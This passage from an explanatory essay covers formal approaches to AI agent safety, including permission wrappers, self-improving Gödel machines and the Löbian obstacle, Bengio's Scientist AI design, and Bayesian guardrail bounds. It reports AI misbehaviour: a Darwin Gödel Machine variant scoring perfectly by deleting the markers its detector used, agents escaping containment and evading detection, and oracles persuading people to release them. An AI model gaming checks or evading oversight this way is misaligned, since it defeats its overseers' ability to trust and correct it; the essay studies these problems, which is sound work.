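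gov_safe allows a program to affect the outside world only while a flag is on. The flag starts off, any check turns it on whatever the result, and nothing turns it off again. A program could therefore run a single check, be refused, and then send out data forever without violating gov_safe. The wrapper doesn't do this, because its code repeats the checks for each directive and stops at a refusal, and McCann proves separately that a refused directive has no effect. Still, gov_safe alone is much weaker than McCann's summary that every effect is governed.

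The proposal and the working system differ greatly in status:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| The architecture and permission types in *Cognito* | Proposed |
| The theorems about Mashin's wrapper, permissions and log | Proved in Rocq, for a formal model |
| A standard form for all workflows, and the claim that they need an opaque component | Argued on paper |
| Mashin's software | Implemented and tested, not proved correct |
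| Whether a language model's answer inside a workflow is true or harmless | Not covered |

The tests compared the formal specification with an implementation on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input exposed a mistake. The name of the permission for running commands was missing from the system's list, so the system refused commands it should have allowed. McCann gives conflicting accounts of whether the tests ran on the deployed software or only on a reference version, so it is unclear how much the tests show about the deployed software.

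### Checking a change before the agent makes it

An agent that can install new software can undo any of these protections, so the obvious precaution is to demand a proof before installation. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* imagines a market in which AI agents sell each other new skills as software modules. A buyer has good reason to distrust the seller, so it runs a proof checker before installing a module. The proof might establish that the module computes the right function, that it leaves the rest of the agent's memory alone, or that its timing leaks no secrets. Isolation is usually the easiest of these to prove, and it may be enough for a module with a minor role.

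The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, applies the idea to an agent's entire program. As Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and a utility function $u$, which measures how well it is doing. While it works, part of its program searches systematically for proofs. It replaces its code with a new program $p$ as soon as it has proved that

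$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid \text{switch to } p \text{ now}]\ >\ \mathbb{E}[u\mid \text{keep searching}].$$

The right-hand side includes the value of better programs that the search might find later. If switching now is worth 5 and continuing to search is worth 8, the inequality is false, so the machine keeps searching. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal, though it is optimal only relative to the axioms and $u$.

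The proof establishes a gain in utility, which may have nothing to do with safety. If $u$ counts the crates a warehouse robot delivers but ignores injuries, a valid proof may favour driving faster through crowded aisles. The machine may also rewrite the proof searcher. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI that covers the design, mentions rewrites that destroy the searcher. After such a rewrite, the machine may make further changes without any proof.

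### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the utility function is right and every version of an agent takes an action only if it has proved in the same theory $T$ that the action is safe. Version 1 is to install version 2, which is better at finding proofs. Version 1 can't work out in advance which actions version 2 will prove safe, or it wouldn't need version 2, so it has to rely on the general principle that whatever version 2 proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this fails, and called the problem the Löbian obstacle.

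Write $\Box S$ for "$T$ proves $S$" (the same symbol as before, with a different meaning). Version 1 needs $\Box S \Rightarrow S$ for every statement $S$ of the form "this action is safe". Löb's theorem, from 1955, establishes that if $T$ proves $\Box S\Rightarrow S$, then $T$ already proves $S$. The proof uses Gödel's technique for constructing sentences about their own provability:

1. Construct a sentence $L$ that is equivalent in $T$ to $\Box L\Rightarrow S$, that is, to "if $L$ has a proof, then $S$".
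2. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L\Rightarrow S$ has one too, because it is equivalent to $L$.
3. If $L$ has a proof, $T$ can confirm this by checking it, so $\Box L$ also has a proof.
4. From proofs of $\Box L\Rightarrow S$ and of $\Box L$, one obtains a proof of $S$. $T$ can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves $\Box L\Rightarrow\Box S$.
5. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box S\Rightarrow S$. Together with step 4, this gives $\Box L\Rightarrow S$.
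6. But $\Box L\Rightarrow S$ is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
7. Since $L$ has a proof, $T$ proves $\Box L$. With step 5, it proves $S$.

These steps work for any statement $S$. If $T$ could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "driving into a crowd is safe". A consistent theory can prove $\Box S\Rightarrow S$ only if it can already prove $S$. Version 1 would therefore have to prove for itself that each of version 2's future actions is safe.

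Version 1 can't approve version 2 on general grounds, even if version 2 is safe and has a proof for everything it does. This problem is separate from the fact that some safe programs have no proof of safety. Limited computing power doesn't remove it, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for provers with bounded time and memory.

### Ways round the obstacle

Version 1 could use a stronger theory than version 2. If $T'$ consists of $T$ and the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true, an agent that reasons in $T'$ can approve one that reasons in $T$. But version 2 can then approve only a successor with a still weaker theory. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each added to the theory that contains the previous ones, has none left after ten generations.

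Another way is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can judge that its successor's conclusions are very likely true without claiming to have proved it. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, an approval based on probabilities is not a proof certificate, and it depends on the quality of the agent's estimates.

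The obstacle arises only when a new version's safety depends on the truth of statements it will prove later. Many changes avoid it. For example, if the new version of a warehouse robot's controller is a fixed formula with a barrier certificate, version 1 can prove it safe directly from the formula and a model of the robot.

Even then, designers can avoid it with a fixed external checker. Every version of the agent has to send its actions, with proofs, through a gate that no version can alter. Consider two claims about version 2:

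- It never acts without a proof that the gate has accepted.
- Everything it does is safe.

The first is a fact about how the system is built, and $T$ may well be able to prove it. The second also requires that the conclusions of accepted proofs be true, which $T$ can't prove about itself in general. With an external gate, the agent doesn't have to assume this. People assume it when they decide to trust the theory and the checker, as they do whenever they use a proof assistant. The agent can then rewrite its planner as often as it likes without proving anything about the new one, because the gate checks what the planner proposes.

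The drawback is that one part of the system can't improve itself. If the agent discovers a better theory, or a mistake in the specification, people have to make the change. All of the agent's actions also have to go through the gate, including actions on the gate itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

No one has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in practice, because it is rarely possible to prove that a change to a complicated program will help. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the proofs with tests in their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). It is a programming agent that edits the code around its language model but leaves the model itself unchanged. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, has it propose a change to itself, and runs the result on programming tasks. It adds working versions to the archive even if they score worse than their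 parents, because they may lead to better ones.

The best version solved 50% of the problems taken from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first. No proof-based system has achieved anything similar. But the result shows improvement only on the tested tasks, and an agent can learn to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted the agent to stop claiming that it had run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector used to recognise such claims.

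Test scores can also be a poor guide to further progress. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-scoring versions often don't have the best descendants, although such systems favour them on the assumption that they will. Its method judges a version by how well its descendants perform, so it is also based on testing.

A self-improving agent could use tests to find useful changes and proofs to ensure that every change preserves a few required properties. It is much easier to prove that the new version can't write to the detector's log than to prove that it is a better programmer. Requiring the first proof would have stopped the removal of the markers if the log had been outside the agent's code.

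### When the core is a language model

In many current agents, a language model does almost everything, including reading messages, deciding what to remember, making plans and selecting tools. The proofs about BDI agents don't carry over to these agents, because those proofs refer to entries in a list of beliefs. A language model has no such list, and nobody knows how to reliably tell from its weights and activations whether it believes that an aisle is empty.

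The architecture can, however, treat the language model as another unreliable sensor. The model has to report its conclusions as typed statements, such as $\mathit{empty}(\text{aisle }4)$, and a small program with readable rules decides what to do with them. Dennis and colleagues already let their model checker try every combination of inputs, so a proof about the small program would hold whatever the language model reported. The number of different statements must stay low, because ten yes-or-no statements have a manageable 1,024 combinations at each step, while free text has far too many. The small program therefore can't take into account anything that the chosen statements can't express.

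The proof also covers only the decisions the small program makes. A rule may ensure that the robot enters an aisle only after a report that the aisle is empty, but the language model still chooses what to fetch and what to write to the staff. In a system like Mashin, the checks establish that the agent is allowed to send e-mail. The agent stays within its permissions even if its message persuades an employee to switch off a safety barrier.

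McCann argues that an opaque component is a mathematical necessity, because no computable function could answer all factual questions correctly. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which doesn't support it. The theorem implies that no program can recognise every function that answers correctly, but such functions could still exist. Language models are themselves computable, as McCann acknowledges. Designers use opaque components because nobody knows how to build readable ones that are equally capable, and that could change.

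### A certified plan and a false belief

Even a completely readable planner can do harm while it follows its rules. Suppose a proof establishes that the warehouse robot enters an aisle only if it believes the aisle is empty:

$$\Box(\mathit{enter}\Rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{empty}),$$

with $\Box$ again meaning "at every future moment". A worker is kneeling behind a pallet in aisle 4, and the camera doesn't see her. The perception module reports that the aisle is empty, the planner chooses a route through it, the checker accepts the plan, and the robot hits her. The proof is still correct. To protect the worker, one would also need

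$$\Box(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{empty}\Rightarrow \mathit{empty}).$$

This has the same form as the principle that version 1 needed about version 2, with belief in place of proof. No logical theorem prevents us from justifying it here, but the evidence has to come from tests of the camera and the software that interprets its images, because the planner's code contains none. If the camera and software miss a person in one occupied aisle out of a thousand, and the robot comes to 20 occupied aisles a day, it will enter an occupied aisle about once every 50 days. Dennis and colleagues hoped to include such error rates in the theorems, for example by proving how often an agent avoids bad states if its sensors are right 98% of the time.

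A second sensor helps if it fails in different situations. The copilot built by Bhattacharyya and colleagues treats a position sensor as reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one of the other two. If tall buildings disturb the satellite signal, the other sensors still agree, and the copilot correctly warns the pilot. But if two sensors share the same error, the rule counts both as reliable and the accurate third sensor as faulty. The copilot then follows its requirements and advises the pilot against the only accurate sensor.

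## Scientist AI: Bengio's proposal for a predictor without goals

The warehouse robot's perception module had no incentive to make its mistake about aisle 4, but a more capable system might misreport on purpose. If its training had rewarded it for deliveries, it could have learned to report that aisle 4 is empty even when it isn't, and a checker that takes such reports as inputs would not detect the error. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, wants to remove this incentive by building a system that learns only to estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no stake in what happens when people read its estimates. He calls it Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

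The proposal responds to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), traces such behaviour to how developers train language models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals such as survival. Developers then reward its answers for their effect on human evaluators, which encourages it to influence people as well as inform them.

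### Affordances, goals and intelligence

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, split agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send e-mails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine prefers winning to losing.
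- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

By this definition, a program that sorts images into two classes has no preference if it only learns the probabilities that fit its data, but it does have a preference if its developers count mistakes about one class double. A language model that has only learned the statistics of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor, but it often produces goal-directed text because it imitates people with goals.

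Bengio's plan is to keep the AI's intelligence but limit its goals and its affordances, or ways of acting on the world. A highly intelligent system with strong goals can't affect the world if it has no way to act. If it has many ways to act but no goals, it has no reason to use them in any particular direction. Scientist AI would output only probabilities, and its training would give it no preferences. However, a probability also affects the world if a government or a bank acts on it. A widely used predictor therefore has greater affordances than it appears to, so the plan depends mostly on the absence of goals.

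### The designs of 2025 and 2026

Bengio and twelve co-authors published the first design in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model generates theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Suppose one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 90% chance that a drug works, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 20% chance. The answer is $0.7\cdot 0.9+0.3\cdot 0.2=0.69$, or 69%. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 90%.

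Bayes' rule determines each theory's weight. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories, and gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the data. The resulting probabilities form the Bayesian posterior.

The 2026 design keeps the posterior as its target but divides the work differently:

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Contextualisation | Rewrites raw text and data as statements that are true or false, and separates observations from people's claims |
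| Predictor | A neural network that estimates the probability of a statement |
| Explainer | Proposes hidden facts that may matter for a question |
| Scaffold | Ordinary program code that calls the other parts and decides what to release |
| Guardrail | Uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm an answer or action may cause, and blocks it if the estimate is too high |

Fornasiere and colleagues call the Predictor the "estimator" and the Explainer the "generator". In symbols, the Predictor returns a number $Q(y\mid x)$, its estimate of the probability of $y$ given $x$, and training pushes this number towards

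$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ statements. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates $P_n$ and nothing else influences its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or too few.

### What happens to a supplier's claim

Suppose the training data include an invoice from Northfield, the chair supplier, with the sentence "We delivered the 40 chairs." An ordinary language model trains on the words themselves and learns to continue them as a supplier would. Contextualisation first turns the sentence into a record of the form "Author A wrote X":

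- Northfield wrote in an invoice on 3 March: "We delivered the 40 chairs."

This statement is true even if no chairs ever arrived, because it reports only what someone communicated. The record keeps the source, place and date. The same treatment works for "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, because somebody either said it or didn't. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

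The claim itself, "Northfield delivered the 40 chairs", becomes a hidden variable, which means the Predictor is not given its truth value. Whenever a record contains a claim X, the design requires the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible explanations of the record, so the Predictor has to assign it a probability.

A small calculation shows how this would work. Let $D$ mean that Northfield delivered the chairs, and suppose it delivers 90% of its orders on time. It sends an invoice for every order it has delivered and for half of those it hasn't. Given the invoice, $I$, the probability of delivery is

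$$P(D\mid I)=\frac{0.9\cdot 1}{0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 0.5}\approx 0.95.$$

Now a second record arrives, $W$, in which the warehouse manager writes that nothing came. The manager would write this in 2% of cases if the chairs had come and in 90% if they hadn't, whatever the invoice claimed. Then

$$P(D\mid I,W)=\frac{0.9\cdot 1\cdot 0.02}{0.9\cdot 1\cdot 0.02+0.1\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.9}\approx 0.29.$$

Both records are still true, since Northfield and the manager did write those sentences. Only the probability of the hidden variable has changed.

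Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the advantage of contextualised data with an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy makes an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the sentence, whereas a model trained on contextualised data treats the copies mainly as evidence about the people who write such things.

The Explainer can also help with harder questions. Suppose someone asks whether the company owes Northfield 400 euros. The Explainer proposes that the answer depends on delivery. If the Predictor puts the probability of a debt at 98% with delivery and 7% without, the combined answer is

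$$0.29\cdot 0.98+0.71\cdot 0.07\approx 0.33.$$

In practice, the system would sample several sets of hidden facts and average the results. It could show these sets to the user as an explanation.

Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Explainer to an untrusted prover and the Predictor to a trusted verifier. The comparison is partly right. If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, averaging over any set of hidden facts gives the same answer, so a bad choice of facts can't bias the answer. But a neural network is never perfectly consistent, so the choice can affect the answer. The Predictor is also very different from the small kernel of a proof assistant, because it is a large trained network whose verdicts are estimates.

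The scaffold runs each answer through the guardrail before releasing it. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm, so the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead.

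### Where contextualisation may fail

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Even the line between facts and claims seems hard to draw. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although it was inferred from many studies, not directly measured or proved. But Bengio and colleagues want scientific theories to enter the data as claims. Whoever writes the program has to settle such cases, and a false statement that enters as a fact will distort the posterior itself.

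The eventual meaning of the hidden variables is also uncertain. On most topics, the data never establish whether X is true, so "X is true" might come to mean "a well-informed person would say X" in the Predictor. The difference matters most when everyone is mistaken, which is when an independent prediction would be most valuable. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. A model may contain information that its answers don't reflect, because it has learned to answer as a person would.

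Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words occur in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A variable with a deviant meaning would have to fit all of these, and it would explain the data less compactly than the truth does. This is plausible for subjects with many measurements, such as chemistry. For people's intentions, which nobody can measure, it is hard to tell the truth from a widely shared belief using the data. They treat the point as an assumption that developers should test, for example by checking whether the Predictor answers "X" and "A said X" differently where it should. They also accept that they have only partly solved the problem of latent knowledge.

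### Consequence invariance

Contextualisation should keep the Predictor from copying people's goals, and a second requirement, consequence invariance, should keep training from creating new ones. Under this requirement, no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This applies to the score that training optimises, the rule for changing the network and the choice among saved versions.

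The requirement forbids several common methods:

- reinforcement learning in which a model acts in an environment and receives rewards for the results;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, which rewards answers for pleasing evaluators;
- training for anticipated future performance, as in some planning methods;
- choosing the saved version whose published forecasts came true most often.

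The reason for the last ban is that publishing a forecast can make it come true, so choosing versions by their success could favour those that influence events. Developers have to compare versions on the fixed dataset instead. Once the consequences of an answer are known, developers can add them as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a later training run. The Predictor may also learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but it can't improve its score by causing them.

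Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possible worlds, each a complete history. Consider any reversible rearrangement $\sigma$ of these worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. Here the past includes the dataset and everything that could have caused it, while published answers belong to the future. Applying $\sigma$ to a Predictor $Q$ gives a new Predictor,

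$$(\sigma Q)(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x),$$

which treats each event as $Q$ treats its rearranged counterpart. Let $J$ be the score that training tries to minimise, and $T(Q\to R)$ the probability that a training step turns a Predictor $Q$ into another Predictor $R$. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)\quad\text{and}\quad T(\sigma Q\to\sigma R)=T(Q\to R).$$

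For example, suppose a marker on a number line moves one step left or right every second. The Predictor publishes a probability $q$ that the next step goes right. If $q$ is between 1/4 and 3/4, publishing it causes the marker to go right with probability $q$, so every forecast in this range is correct. The Predictor could therefore push the marker towards $+10$ without making an inaccurate forecast, by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of $+10$ and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

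Let $\sigma$ swap left and right. The mirror image of this Predictor pushes the marker towards $-10$. An objective that is invariant under $\sigma$ must give both Predictors the same score, so it can't contain a bonus for reaching $+10$.

One can also ask that the Predictor be its own mirror image. For a marker at position $z$, this means

$$Q(\text{right}\mid -z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid z).$$

A symmetric Predictor that publishes 3/4 at $+5$ must publish 1/4 at $-5$. Pushing the marker to $+10$ requires publishing 3/4 at both positions, so a symmetric Predictor can't do it. It can still push the marker to 0, because the strategy for doing so is its own mirror image.

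The ideal posterior has this symmetry, but a partly trained network almost certainly doesn't, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require symmetry only of the training process. Symmetry doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a Predictor that answers 50% to everything also has it.

The strength of the definition depends on how many symmetries exist. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, aren't interchangeable the way left and right are on a number line. Bengio and colleagues point out that future random noise can always be rearranged, which gives many symmetries. They don't analyse how many of these protect against a given harmful event, though they call this a critical caveat. They also admit that invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't fully worked out how the formal definition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

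### Predictions that fulfil themselves

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the team's result at the World Cup. The player could be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A system that only publishes numbers can also influence the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose a bank will fail with a probability of 5% if the published forecast is 5%. If the published forecast is 99%, customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the bank will fail with a probability of 99%. Either forecast would be correct if published. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't. For a correct forecast $p$, this error averages $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 99%. Training that scored published forecasts against events would therefore reward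 the system for causing the bank run.

Scientist AI would train on hypothetical questions instead: if the system were to publish the answer $q$, how likely would the bank be to fail? It learns the answer for each $q$, and its score doesn't depend on which one anybody publishes. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that remains correct once people have read it:

$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\bigr).$$

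The word "do" marks an intervention, so $q$ appears because the system publishes it and is not evidence about the bank. In the example, 5% and 99% both satisfy the equation. Other cases may have no solution, and the scaffold then uses the closest match.

Someone must choose which solution to publish. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to prefer the one with the lower risk of harm, which is 5%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. This rule also gives 5% here, but if the alternatives were 5% and 60%, it would choose 60%, and publishing that forecast would start the bank run. A rule that ignores consequences can still cause harm, so the choice requires a value judgement. The advantage of the design is that this judgement is in readable code that people can examine.

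The approach also requires accurate answers about forecasts that nobody published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training data.

### Earlier oracles

AI researchers have long discussed oracles, systems that only answer questions. Much of that work assumes that the oracle is already superintelligent and may have goals, and focuses on how to confine it. Such an oracle may use its answers to persuade people to release it. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

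Scientist AI borrows the idea of cutting the link between an answer's effects and the reward, but Bengio and colleagues want to cut it from the first step of training, so that the system is unlikely to develop any preferences. If this works, there is no hostile system to contain, but if it fails, the system may be as dangerous as any other oracle, and people may trust it more.

### Predicting an agent and being one

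To estimate whether an invoice is fraudulent, the Predictor has to model how fraudsters think, including their plans and lies. Like a detective, it can do this without becoming a fraudster. Unlike an agent, whose output depends on its goals, a forecaster bases its answer on the evidence. An honest forecaster would therefore give the same answer if the consequences of that answer changed but the evidence didn't.

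However, a user can easily turn the forecasts into actions. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could, in principle, recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities from the Predictor by asking how likely an author was to write each possible word next. Someone could repeatedly ask what a skilled hacker would type and then type it. The user and the Predictor would together do the work of a hacker, even though the Predictor would still have no goals.

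To prevent this, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only about facts, not about what agents would do. For example, users could not ask, "What would an expert chemist do in my position to make LSD?" Another copy of Scientist AI would filter out such questions, along with others that are likely to cause serious harm. The filter has to predict what people will do with an answer, so the system can still predict what agents would do, and safety depends on who can use that ability.

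### Can accurate prediction lead to hidden goals?

Many researchers expect any sufficiently capable system with a lasting aim to seek power and protect itself, since both help with almost any aim. Predicting well might be such an aim. A system with that aim could try to improve its scores by making the world more predictable, or by influencing which data its developers collect next.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data are fixed, so influencing the world can't improve the current score. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long plans harder. Training starts from a random network, which is very unlikely to have a lasting goal because that would require many coordinated choices. Their 2026 theorem builds on this idea to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

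This removes the incentive but doesn't fully answer the objection. Training scores the network's answers, not how it arrives at them. A network might develop an internal planner because planning helps it predict agents that plan, and the planner might then influence answers that training hardly tested. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain a hidden goal, but argue that it could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors on questions about safety, and that training penalises such errors. The strength of this argument depends on how well training covers those questions.

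### Tools, scaffolds and competition

Another objection predates Scientist AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outcompete systems that only make predictions, for two reasons. Agents are more useful because they act without waiting for a person. They may also become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next.

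Bengio and colleagues answer that the system as a whole can act even if the Predictor doesn't. The scaffold can search databases, run programs and call other models, and its goals are written in code that people can audit. Any learned part that chooses which tools to use should aim only to improve predictions, not to affect the world. The scaffold may also call an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to decide which of the agent's actions to allow.

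This makes the design more useful, but it also brings back agency. Bengio and colleagues state that such a system may be an agent and that their safety argument doesn't cover it. Readable code doesn't guarantee safety either. A hundred-line scaffold that repeatedly asks the Predictor "which action is most likely to increase profits?" and carries out the answer is easy to read, but its effects are as hard to foresee as the answers. Much then depends on the guardrail and on how well its designers have defined harm. The Predictor can't make up for a poor definition, because it has no goal of preventing harm. LawZero describes the result of its training as "neither sycophant nor schemer" and concedes that this doesn't make the system morally good.

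Whether Scientist AI can compete with existing agents is a harder question to answer. Agents such as Claude already write proofs of millions of lines, while nobody has shown that a system like Scientist AI can match them at any task. LawZero also has to train the Predictor from scratch, because it isn't supposed to start from an existing language model. The Predictor wouldn't look for new evidence on its own, either. If two theories fit the data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues expect it to average over both, so people or a scaffold would have to design an experiment to decide between them.

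When Scientist AI is used as a guardrail, it doesn't have to replace agents, so how it compares with them matters less. It still has to understand their plans well enough to predict the harm they could cause, which may require similar capabilities. A developer in a hurry can also run an agent without a guardrail, unless customers or regulators require one.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, Scientist AI was still mainly a design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July, contains no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but they report no results.

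The one experimental study presented on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tested existing language models, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read one sentence in particular, then asked them which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might use them to recognise that it is in training. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it is not evidence that a Predictor without goals will work.

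LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

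## What has been proved about the safety of Scientist AI

A guardrail has to judge an action before its effects are known, and several theories may fit the data but imply different risks. Theorems from 2024 bound the risk here for a guardrail that can calculate exact probabilities. The Predictor in Scientist AI is a neural network that only approximates them, so a theorem from 2026 addresses how likely training is to produce a network whose errors are dangerous.

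### Giving weight to pessimistic theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the right expert is in the minority, the committee's average estimate of a risk may be too low, but its highest estimate can't be, because it is at least as high as the right expert's. In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail should take pessimistic theories into account only if they are plausible enough.

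Suppose four theories remain, and each implies a different chance that a proposed action causes harm:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The probability-weighted average risk is about 3%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action, even though the risk is 20% if C is true.

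One of the rules that Bengio and colleagues analyse multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the theory with the largest product. Here that is C, so the guardrail assumes a risk of 20%. They prove that after enough data this estimate is never below the true risk, under these conditions:

- the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution;
- the theories are all different, and one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on;
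- the true theory is among them and had a prior probability above zero.

Under these conditions the true theory $\tau^*$ eventually has the highest posterior probability. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory that the rule selects, $p$ the posterior probability of a theory and $h$ the chance of harm if it is true. Then

$$p(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

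The left inequality holds because no theory is more probable than $\tau^*$, and the right one holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $p(\tau^*)$ gives $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$. The proof doesn't establish how much data is needed, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet. The 20% in the example is far too low if D is the true theory.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but its posterior probability is unlikely to fall far. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of this probability, $1/p(\tau^*)$, never rises on average. It is a supermartingale, like the function that bounded the robot's chance of falling off its platform. By the same argument, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior probability never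 falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability.

For this case they use a different rule. Sort the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. With $\alpha=5\%$, the guardrail keeps A, B (30 of 90) and C (9 of 99) but drops D (1 of 100). It then uses the highest risk among the theories it has kept, again 20%. The theorem is that if

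$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ this estimate is never below the true risk, at any time and for any action.

This condition can make the guardrail extremely cautious. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. The guardrail then has to keep D and assume a risk of 90%. A prior broad enough to include the truth about a complicated world spreads its probability over a vast number of theories, so $\alpha$ would have to be far smaller. Almost any theory the data haven't ruled out could then block an action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

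The true theory also has to be on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the guardrail's list contains only two theories, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. The posterior will swing between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty about each in turn. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the bounds, says further work should begin with this condition and the requirement that the list be countable.

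Another difficulty is that two theories of harm, "a worker was injured" and "the system recorded an injury", fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories on the list until the first tampering, so the guardrail can try to prevent that tampering, provided that the true theory counts it as harm.

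### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a "bandit", a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of features it has from a hidden list, and each reward varies randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit equals the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also dangerous, just as a company's profits can conflict with safety.

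There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible hidden lists, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Each guardrail rejected arms whose estimated risk of explosion exceeded a limit $C$. The results come from 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

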